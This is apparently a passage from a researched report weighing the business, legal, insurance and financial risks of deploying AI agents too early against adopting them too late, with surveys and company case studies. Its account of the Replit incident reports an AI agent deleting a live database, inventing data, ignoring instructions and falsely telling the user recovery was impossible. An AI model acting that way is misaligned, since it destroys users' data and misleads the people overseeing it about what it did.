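Few surveys list both the harms of AI and the failure to adopt it as risks, but the insurance broker Willis did so in a survey of directors and officers. In Willis' *Geopolitical and AI-related risks among top concerns for directors and officers worldwide* (2026), 56% of respondents rated AI a very or extremely important risk, rising to 71% in North America. *Directors Cite Geopolitical Risk at 59% and AI at 56%*, a summary of the results, reports that half of respondents named errors and misinformation as a key concern about AI, 40% named fraud carried out with AI, and 38% named a failure to adopt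 it strategically. These results suggest that directors worry somewhat more about what AI might do than about adopting it badly or late. Both concerns help Willis sell liability insurance for directors.

### Experiments with managers

Some recent experiments test what changes managers' minds, which surveys can't show. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,000 British and American managers each watched one of three short videos. A video about AI displacing workers reduced their intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations compared with a neutral video. About two thirds of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. A video about productivity gains had no significant average effect, probably because most managers already expected such gains.

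Middle managers may therefore delay AI that their superiors want. A team leader whose staff would lose their jobs to the claims agent has reasons to find fault with it that have nothing to do with claimants. She may also be best placed to notice real faults.

Other experiments tested the effect of news about rivals. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, surveyed 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries. On average, the firms underestimated the share of similar domestic firms investing in AI by 14 percentage points. The researchers gave half the firms the true figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy. Those firms planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% for the rest.

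Most firms in the experiment made the opposite mistake from the two boards in the earlier example, which overestimated each other and rushed into deployment. Accurate information made these firms keener to invest. The effect came from beliefs about domestic firms, while beliefs about foreign ones had no clear effect. Firms may have feared falling behind or concluded that AI was more useful than they had thought. The response was stronger in less concentrated markets, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

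The evidence from other countries is mixed. In an experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, found that similar information raised plans to adopt robotics by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans for AI, though they couldn't rule out a modest one. Menkhoff, in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave German firms facts about AI's productivity gains and its adoption in their industry. Where the respondent had high decision authority, the firm was more likely to have adopted AI a year later. Actual adoption is stronger evidence than stated plans, but it doesn't show whether the firms adopted too early.

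These experiments show that managers respond to news about jobs and rivals, but they don't test whether employers punish a bad launch more than a missed opportunity. The evidence for a bias in blame therefore still comes mostly from research on vaccines, football coaches and a hypothetical consultant.

### What directors have to show a court

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts rarely ask whether a board made the right decision. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who can't overturn that presumption will usually lose, however badly the decision turned out.

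In two Delaware cases, the courts judged directors by their process rather than the outcome. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, with no valuation study. The state's Supreme Court held that they had breached their duty of care, even though the sale price was well above the market price of the shares. In the Citigroup case of 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that directors should have protected the bank from enormous losses on subprime mortgages. The board had a system for monitoring risk, although it failed to prevent those losses.

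Directors also have a duty of oversight, which dates from the Caremark case of 1996. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' case proceed because the board allegedly had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, the most important risk the company faced.

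Treating claimants lawfully is about as central to an insurer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A board would have a good defence if it had received regular reports on the agent's wrongful refusals, even if the reports turned out to be wrong, but it would be in more trouble if it had never asked for any. Even then, shareholders would have to prove bad faith, and many Delaware companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. Directors therefore seldom pay out of their own pockets for either error, though a lawsuit can still take up their time and damage their reputations.

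In Aronson v. Lewis (1984), Delaware's Supreme Court said that the business judgment rule can cover a conscious decision not to act, but doesn't cover directors who fail to act without making a conscious decision. If the insurer's board discusses the agent, compares it with a pilot and votes to wait, the rule probably protects that choice. The rule doesn't apply if the board never makes a decision and the agent just slips from one meeting's agenda to the next until its sponsor gives up.

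The oversight duty still slightly favours caution, because it applies most clearly to lawbreaking and safety. The Citigroup decision makes it hard to sue directors over ordinary business risk, which would include losing customers to a rival with better AI. But a board can satisfy the duty by documenting its questions and monitoring the answers, without delaying anything, so an insurer with thorough records can still deploy too early.

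Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that if a board's register doesn't list the AI agents in its business, the board "cannot show that it considered the risks" of those agents. They are promoting their own legal registry for AI agents, and "cannot" is too strong, because minutes or a board paper could also show it. But a lawyer would probably ask for the register early, and a missing entry would be hard to explain.

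They also cite an Australian judgment of March 2026, ASIC v Bekier. The Federal Court found that two senior executives of the casino company Star Entertainment had breached their duty of care, partly by failing to inform the board of risks or escalate them properly. The court dismissed the claims against the non-executive directors. The insurer's claims director might conclude that she should put her doubts about the agent in writing and escalate them. That would help the board, but it would also protect her if the board launched the agent anyway.

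The same argument applies to inaction risk. If the register has no row for it, the board will find it harder to show that it considered the risk of waiting. Blycha and colleagues say that directors' duties extend to the opportunities AI creates, and they quote the chair of Australia's corporate regulator, who said in March that every director should embrace AI to understand its risks and benefits. Intelligent Insurer's *AI D&O risks jump 30% as board readiness lags* (2026) reports that North American boards face growing scrutiny over how they deploy AI and whether they are adopting it fast enough. Suing a board over late adoption is harder than scrutinizing it, because a shareholder would have to show what the company would have earned with an agent it never used and then overcome the business judgment rule.

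### The tugs without radios

Courts have sometimes held companies liable for not adopting a technology. The classic American case is The T.J. Hooper, decided in 1932. In 1928, a storm sank coal barges that two tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that this did not excuse the owners, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

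In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand expressed the idea as a formula. In the notation used for risk registers, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < pc$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent and $c$ is the size of that harm. Suppose a hospital could spend £200,000 a year on an AI system that would catch four cancers its doctors would otherwise miss, and each missed cancer causes £150,000 of harm. The hospital would be saving £200,000 at a cost to patients of £600,000. By Hand's formula that is negligent, although courts usually give more weight to customary practice in medicine than they do in shipping.

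Radios would have protected the barges and their cargo, whereas the insurer's claims agent mainly saves the insurer money. If the insurer adopts the agent late, its shareholders lose profits, but claimants lose nothing they are legally entitled to. The T.J. Hooper therefore supports liability for omitting a safety measure, but provides little support for a complaint about lost savings. Radio was also well established by 1928, while a company can reasonably argue that it needs more evidence about a new AI agent.

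The case could even lead companies to deploy AI more cautiously. Blycha and colleagues argue that the standard of care rises as effective and affordable controls become available. If most insurers could buy a reliable tool that detected an agent's wrongful refusals, an insurer that ran its agent without one might be liable, as the tug owners were.

In most other circumstances, the law treats action more harshly than inaction. Ritov and Baron noted that manufacturers were liable for harm from the vaccines they made, but not for harm from deciding not to make one. In 1987, the only US maker of one childhood vaccine set aside 70% of the vaccine's price for legal claims. A company with a useful but imperfect AI system faces the same imbalance, because people the system injures can sue, while people it would have helped usually can't.

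### What insurance will pay for

Insurers cover some AI losses for a yearly premium. Many older policies didn't mention AI, so an AI failure might fall under general liability, professional liability or cyber cover depending on what happened. Some insurers have since narrowed that cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude injury or damage arising from generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability.

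Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the startup Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy for legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurance could therefore cover a chatbot failure at one company but not the same failure at another, and a company that deploys an agent without reading its insurance policies may wrongly believe it is covered.

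The loss from adopting AI too late is close to uninsurable. Insurers generally cover accidents that they can measure and that the policyholder doesn't control. A company chooses when to adopt AI, and nobody can observe the profit it would have made by choosing differently. If it were insured against adopting too late, it could turn down every AI project and then claim for the missing profits. Business interruption insurance pays for lost profits, but only after an event such as a fire. The nearest substitute is directors' liability insurance, which might pay the legal costs if shareholders sued the board for moving too slowly, but wouldn't compensate the company for the customers it lost.

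Insurance can still improve a risk register, because the premium is an outside estimate of the risk of deploying AI, though nobody sells a comparable estimate of the risk of not adopting it. Suppose the claims insurer, which buys cover like any other company, wants £50 million of cover against a serious failure of its AI agent. The agent's sponsor puts the yearly chance of a £200 million failure at 2%, so the average payout would be £1 million a year, and a premium of £1.5 million would look reasonable. If the underwriter asked for £5 million, the board should find out why an outsider with money at stake thought the agent was so much riskier than the sponsor did.

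The same policy could also lead the board to underestimate the risk. It would leave £150 million of the loss uninsured, but staff who recorded the risk as "shared" might reduce its score as if the policy covered the whole loss.

Cheap insurance could encourage companies to deploy more AI. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation where a language model made the decisions of 300 imaginary companies. The companies could rent AI from four suppliers, and in three of the six runs they could also buy insurance against operational losses from AI. After 300 simulated days, 84.38% of companies used AI in the runs with insurance, compared with 74.97% in the runs without it. In total, 4 companies went bankrupt in the three runs with insurance and 13 in the three without.

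This finding comes from a simulation and is weak evidence about real insurance policies. The language model may have behaved as companies do in textbooks. Yuan and colleagues also held moral hazard constant, so they didn't test whether insured companies became more careless. That matters for premature deployment, because if the insurer cut its daily checks knowing that a policy would cover mistakes, more insurance could lead to more wrongful refusals as well as more AI.

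### What lenders charge

Lenders already charge companies for uncertainty about AI. In the bond study described earlier, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that companies pay nearly 8 basis points (0.08 percentage points) more interest for each standard deviation of exposure to generative AI. A company one standard deviation more exposed would pay about £400,000 more a year on £500 million of refinanced debt. They estimate that the extra interest totals $1.39 billion a year across roughly $1.74 trillion of highly exposed companies' bonds.

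Exposure in this study means how much of employees' work generative AI could affect, not how much AI the company uses. An exposed company might pay the higher rate whether it has deployed an agent or refused one, so the spread can't show which of the two errors lenders fear more.

The effect was larger for companies with fragile credit and weaker governance. Lenders may trust well-governed companies to take fewer reckless risks. If so, a good approval process could slightly reduce a company's borrowing costs. But one sign of strong governance in the study was chief executive pay that closely followed the share price, and such pay can also tempt chief executives to take reckless risks. The sample excluded financial companies, so it provides no direct evidence about insurers.

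### Harm that comes back to the company

Liability makes companies pay for some of the harm their AI does to others. Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot said. In Mobley v. Workday, a US court in 2024 allowed the case to proceed on the claim that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an agent of the employers using it. Blycha and colleagues argue that a company can't escape liability by calling an AI agent unpredictable. Public cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made that kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody could foresee the particular mistake.

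The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, concluded in a July 2026 legal statement that existing private law can generally deal with accidental harm from AI. It left open how liability works when an agent acts alone over many steps, and when several AI systems each contribute to the damage. Both questions could arise if the insurer's agent combined a rented model with another supplier's fraud detector and wrongly refused a claim.

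Regulation can make a company record harm to outsiders before anyone sues. California's privacy rules have required risk assessments since January 2026, and its rules on automated technology used for significant decisions about people take effect in January 2027. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires a company to reclassify a system if modifying it creates a new or higher risk. This requirement is directly relevant to agents that a committee approves once and does not review again.

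Claimants still bear much of the harm. Suppose the claims agent wrongly refuses £5 million of valid claims a year, and the claimants who appeal recover £1 million. The insurer keeps the other £4 million, which appears in the agent's results as a saving. If a regulator had a one-in-four chance of noticing, the penalty would have to be £16 million to cancel that saving on average. With a smaller penalty, the insurer would be better off not checking too closely for the agent's mistakes.

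Bankruptcy also limits what a company pays. Suppose an insurer with £100 million of capital deploys an AI agent that has a 2% chance each year of a serious failure, which would cause claimants £200 million of harm. The expected harm is £4 million a year, but shareholders can lose no more than £100 million, so their expected loss is £2 million. If the agent prevents £3 million a year in lost business, deploying it leaves shareholders £1 million a year better off on average. Everyone together is £1 million worse off, because claimants and other creditors bear the remaining £2 million of expected harm. Compulsory insurance or higher capital requirements would make the company bear more of that loss.

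Stricter liability would help with both problems, but it would discourage some AI systems that benefit outsiders. A family waiting for a payout after a flood might have received it weeks earlier if the insurer had approved a good AI agent. The family has no legal claim against the insurer for that decision and probably doesn't know about it.

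## What happened to companies that deployed and to those that held back

If companies usually deploy AI too early, many of those that went ahead should have made losses that a pilot would have avoided, and if they usually wait too long, those that held back should be losing ground. The best surveys show small gains from AI for the average company up to the end of 2025, so most companies probably lost little by waiting until then. The surveys provide much less evidence about high-stakes agents, which few companies had.

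### Small gains for the average company

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. Three central banks and a university ran the surveys, and none of them sells AI or advice on it. Executives at 89% of firms reported no effect on sales per employee, and over 90% reported none on employment. In the February version of the paper, the share reporting no effect was over 80%.

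Only 11% of the firms reported an effect on productivity, but about 31% didn't use AI. If every firm that reported an effect was a user, about 16% of users saw one. To estimate an average, the researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. This gave a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years across all firms, or an average of about 2.6% among those that reported a change.

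An insurer could use this average to check its risk register. If it collects £500 million a year in premiums, a 0.29% gain is about £1.5 million in extra sales, and much less in profit. The strategy team in the earlier example expected to lose £3 million a year by not adopting the claims agent. That estimate could be right, since an agent that settles claims does far more than a chatbot that drafts emails, but the team should explain why it is so much higher than what most firms have seen.

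American finance chiefs report larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 of them around the end of 2025, mostly through a panel run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks. They measured productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker, and they also calculated a figure from the executives' other answers:

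$$\Delta \ln(Y/L) = \Delta \ln Y - \Delta \ln L$$

Here $\Delta \ln Y$ is the growth in revenue that an executive attributes to AI, and $\Delta \ln L$ is the growth in employment attributed to it. The averages were quite different:

| Productivity gain from AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay, because companies have to experiment and train staff before revenue rises. The gain reported for 2025 matches the one implied for 2026, which fits that explanation, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, who may just be optimistic. A committee that accepts a sponsor's estimate of time saved could therefore overstate what the company will earn.

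The median firm also expected to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026, according to *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (2026). That would buy subscriptions and perhaps some training. The median firm's gain in 2025 was zero on both measures. Firms that invested in AI gained more than those that didn't, but spending more made only a modest difference. This is mildly encouraging for a company that wants to start small, although the firms chose whether to invest, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

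Just over 40% of the firms did not invest in AI in 2025. Of those, 42% said they held back because the technology was immature and 33% because its capabilities were uncertain, while only 7% were unimpressed by it. These are sensible reasons to wait, and many of these firms planned to invest soon, since 85% of all respondents expected to do so in 2026.

### Returns, and the figure of 95%

Chief executives report more mixed results. PwC surveyed 4,454 of them about AI's effects over the previous 12 months for *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026). Most (56%) had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs, while 44% had seen at least one of these benefits, including 12% who had seen both. Costs had risen at 22% of companies. PwC reports that the 12% had used AI more widely and built better foundations for it, such as formal risk processes. However, PwC sells help with those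 foundations, and companies already making money from AI have more reason to use it widely.

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return" from generative AI. Many news outlets presented this as an MIT finding that 95% of company pilots fail, which the report's chart contradicts. Of the organisations studied, 60% had investigated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into use. So 80% never ran a pilot, and about a quarter of those that did were successful.

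Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out several other problems with the 5% figure. It seems to come from interviews with 52 organisations, so it may represent only two or three of them. If it was three, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1% to 16%. A tool counted as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so one that broke even was a failure. The figure also excludes general chatbots, which 40% of organisations had successfully implemented. All four people behind the report were working on AI agents, and it recommended agent frameworks as the remedy.

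Wiblin calls a success rate of 25% very impressive for the models of 2024. That seems generous, since the rate might rest on three companies. A pilot that goes no further can also be worth the money if it prevents a bad deployment, and the report cannot distinguish those pilots from good systems that a company abandoned.

### What programmers gained

Software companies adopted AI early and keep detailed records of their work, so they are a good place to look for what non-adopters give up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief wanted to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The company came close to doubling that number in the tenth month.

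The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with continued use. A rival that began a year later might therefore need most of another year to catch up, even with the same tools. But output hardly rose in older parts of the codebase, so an insurer with claims software from the 1990s might gain much less. The company also paid for unlimited use of commercial AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

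AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers and matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers using the newest tools saved 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose in four large app stores, but people didn't use new apps any more than before.

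Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that follows the writing of code, such as reviewing it. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model makes the effect easy to see. Let $A$ be the AI's output and $H$ the human work, both starting at 1 and given equal weight. Final output is then

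$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $A$ rises to 2.8 and $H$ stays at 1, $Y$ rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of AI output would raise $Y$ by no more than 26%.

The insurer would have the same problem if an agent drafted decisions almost three times as fast but handlers still had to check every one. It could get more of the gain by checking less. Something similar happened at the company He and colleagues studied. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated review came to cover more code changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the company may have lost nothing, but a wrongly refused claim is harder to notice than broken code.

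Demirer and colleagues didn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which is most of what an insurer would produce. They also had little information on quality. So a company that doesn't adopt AI probably gives up a substantial amount of programming work, but not as much finished software as one would expect from the early numbers.

### Losses that executives report

Surveys report large losses from AI, but most don't define a loss. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion, and 99% reported financial losses from "AI-related risks". Nearly two thirds had lost more than $1 million, and the average loss among affected companies was $4.4 million. EY doesn't explain in its release whether these figures include fines, staff time and failed projects, or only direct damage. In a longer article, EY attributes the losses to AI-related "incidents",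 a narrower term than "risks".

In the survey by EY, which sells services for managing AI risk, the most common problems were breaches of AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). The total could count a company that used more electricity than planned alongside one that discriminated against customers. The $4.4 million is less than half a per cent of revenue for any company surveyed, and 79% reported better efficiency and productivity, so most of these companies may have gained more than they lost.

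The security vendor WitnessAI paid for a Harris Poll of 300 senior decision-makers in spring 2026. IT Brief New Zealand reports that 86% had investigated a security or operational problem involving AI over the previous year. An investigation can find nothing wrong, so this isn't a rate of harm. According to WitnessAI (2026), 43% of respondents had AI-related security incidents that cost them $2 million or more over the year, but only 21% said their single worst incident had cost $1 million or more. If both answers are accurate, at least 22% reached $2 million through three or more incidents that each cost less than $1 million. That is possible, but respondents may also have been guessing or counting different things in the two answers.

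None of these surveys covers what companies lost by going without AI. They also don't cover whether a pilot would have prevented the losses from deploying it, so they can't show which deployments were premature.

### Too few agents to judge

Public records of incidents show what AI agents can do wrong, but nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. According to Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why*, only 7% of 951 companies surveyed in 2026 had fully autonomous agents in regular use. The most common arrangement, at 38%, was to require human approval.

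Seven per cent of 951 is about 67 companies. If each had the same 2% yearly chance of a serious failure as the insurer's agent, the chance that none of them had one in a given year would be $0.98^{67}$, or about 26%. A year without a serious failure would therefore be weak evidence that agents were safe enough to deploy.

The insurer's agent was worth deploying only if its yearly chance of serious failure was below 1.5%. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, someone would have to observe $n$ years of company use without a failure, where

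$$(1 - 0.015)^n \leq 0.05$$

This takes about 200 company-years. It would take more if many of the companies rented the same model, because one bad update could affect them all at once.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of companies with revenue of $1 billion or more that were scaling AI agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at about 22%. Product Impact Pod's *Four Enterprise Agentic AI Failures Disclosed in Q1* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of agent projects will be canceled because of rising costs, unclear value and poor risk controls. A company that cancels because of poor controls may have started too early, but it may also have stopped before the project did harm.

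### Five companies that went ahead

Surveys can't show whether a particular decision was reasonable. To judge that, one would want to know what the company knew, who approved the system, what it cost and whether the company reversed the decision, but companies rarely publish all four.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and would add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who had publicly championed the project, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people for customer service again. It hasn't published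 how much money it lost through poorer service, and the savings may well have exceeded the loss. If so, Klarna was right to deploy the assistant but relied on it too heavily.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia seems to have acted on worse information. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. It admitted its assessment hadn't adequately considered all the relevant business factors. The bank could probably have avoided this embarrassment by collecting a few more weeks of call data before the announcement. It didn't publish the assessment or name the people who approved it.

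Ford mistakenly treated AI as a replacement for experience. In a commentary presented in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Ryan McManus, who advises boards on AI, describes how Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems to replace veteran engineers. The systems disappointed, and a Ford vice president admitted that the company had mistakenly expected AI and its existing design requirements to be enough. Ford rehired veteran engineers, who trained the systems and mentored younger staff, and it later returned to the top of a well-known quality ranking. McManus gives no figure for the cost. Ford corrected the deployment without abandoning it, which suggests that the cameras were useful and the staffing decision was premature.

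In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database during an experiment by Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had already seen the agent invent data and ignore instructions, but it still had access to the live records of more than 1,000 companies and executives. He was both the sponsor and the user, so no committee approved this. Lemkin restored the data despite messages from the agent that this was impossible, so the direct damage was small. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. It was reasonable to try the agent, but the trial should have used a copy of the data instead of the live records.

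Character.AI is the most serious of the five cases, and there is unusually good evidence of what people knew beforehand. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot at Google. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google executives refused to release it because it didn't meet the company's safety and fairness standards. The founders left in 2021 and launched a service for talking to AI characters. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, and other families later sued too. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

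The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Google had rehired the founders in 2024, in a deal that press reports valued at about $2.7 billion, and the company had lost much of its research team, so blaming the lawsuits alone would be too simple. Because of that deal, early investors could have profited from a launch that was disastrous for some users' families. The launch looks premature by the social test, but whether it was premature by the private test may depend on when an investor sold.

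### Companies that were late

Chegg is the usual example of a company that lost business to AI. It sold homework help by subscription, and in May 2023 its chief executive said that ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers. The shares lost almost half their value in a day. In October 2025 Chegg cut 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a fall in visitors from Google.

Chegg announced its own study assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, so it wasn't especially slow to adopt AI. It was hurt because students could now use other companies' AI to get, for free, much of what it charged for. Releasing its assistant earlier might have kept some of those students, but they would still have had a free alternative. If Chegg had recorded this in a risk register as "failing to adopt AI", it would have been looking for the wrong remedy.

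Google is a better example of real delay. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google held back chatbots like the one Shazeer and De Freitas had built. It then hurried to release its own, Bard. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting to the error, to the lost lead or to both. Google later used its Gemini models to catch up, but few companies have its money and researchers. A small insurer that fell behind might not recover.

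It is hard to find an established company that clearly declined because it adopted AI late. One reason may be that useful AI agents are so new. A business that loses 2% of its customers to faster rivals each year will still look healthy after two years, and its managers will have several other explanations for the loss.

Comparisons between many firms don't settle whether deploying AI helps companies either. In British data, Yotzov and colleagues found that firms using AI were larger, more productive and better paying than other firms, and that their productivity had grown faster in 2025. AI may have helped, but well-run firms are also more likely to try it. He and colleagues faced the same problem within one company, where early adopters were already far more productive than other developers before using the tools, so they compared each developer with their own earlier record. Nobody has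 made this kind of before-and-after comparison for a large sample of companies using AI agents.

### The case that large companies are too slow

McManus thinks American companies should adopt AI faster, despite what happened at Ford. He blames the delay on a shortage of people who understand AI, on caution, and on managers protecting themselves, and he warns that competitors won't wait. His evidence is mostly about attention and oversight. In one survey, 65% of public company directors ranked AI as the top issue on their board's agenda, but only 22% of S&P 500 companies disclosed board oversight of it. This suggests that boards are anxious and perhaps unprepared, which could lead them either to deploy AI too hastily or to hold back too long.

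A stronger argument for speed is that the surveys of past gains mostly cover AI from 2023 to 2025, and the models available in late 2026 can do much more. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues forecast a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain over the last three. If they are right, a company that lost little by waiting until 2025 could lose much more by waiting until 2028. The programmers' slow improvement adds to the loss, because a late company can buy the latest model at once but its staff will still lack ten months of practice.

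Large companies also seem slow to move AI from pilot to full use. Challapally and colleagues reported that the best mid-sized companies took about 90 days to do so, while companies with revenue above $100 million took nine months or longer. But this compares top performers with ordinary large companies, which usually have more systems to connect and more people they could harm. And in McKinsey's figures, large companies are well ahead of small ones in scaling agents.

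This is a good reason to start learning soon, but an insurer's claims handlers could get a year's practice with an agent that only recommends settlements.

### What never makes the news

This section includes more cases of early deployment than of delay, but that would probably be true even if delay were the more common mistake. Suppose 100 companies deploy too early and 300 wait too long. If journalists hear about one in five of the early deployments but only one in a hundred of the delays, they will report 20 companies that deployed too early and three that waited too long. Early deployment will look nearly seven times as common as delay, although it is only a third as common.

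Some bad deployments stay hidden too. The public learned that Commonwealth Bank's assessment was poor because a union challenged it, and the 45 people whose jobs were at risk had a strong reason to complain. Policyholders who each lose a small claim have much less reason to do so. Companies that save money with AI, and the suppliers that sold them the systems, have good reason to announce it early, and Klarna made its first announcement after one month.

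Even a full list of outcomes would not show what each company expected when it decided. To find that out, researchers would need the forecasts, the test results and the options the committee rejected. Companies seldom release these unless a court or regulator forces them to.

An insurer could learn more from its own offices. If it had 20, it could randomly choose ten to start using the claims agent in March and have the other ten wait until September. It could then estimate the effect of a six-month delay by comparing the two groups' costs, wrongful refusals and lost customers. Like a short pilot, though, the trial would almost certainly miss the rare £200 million failure.
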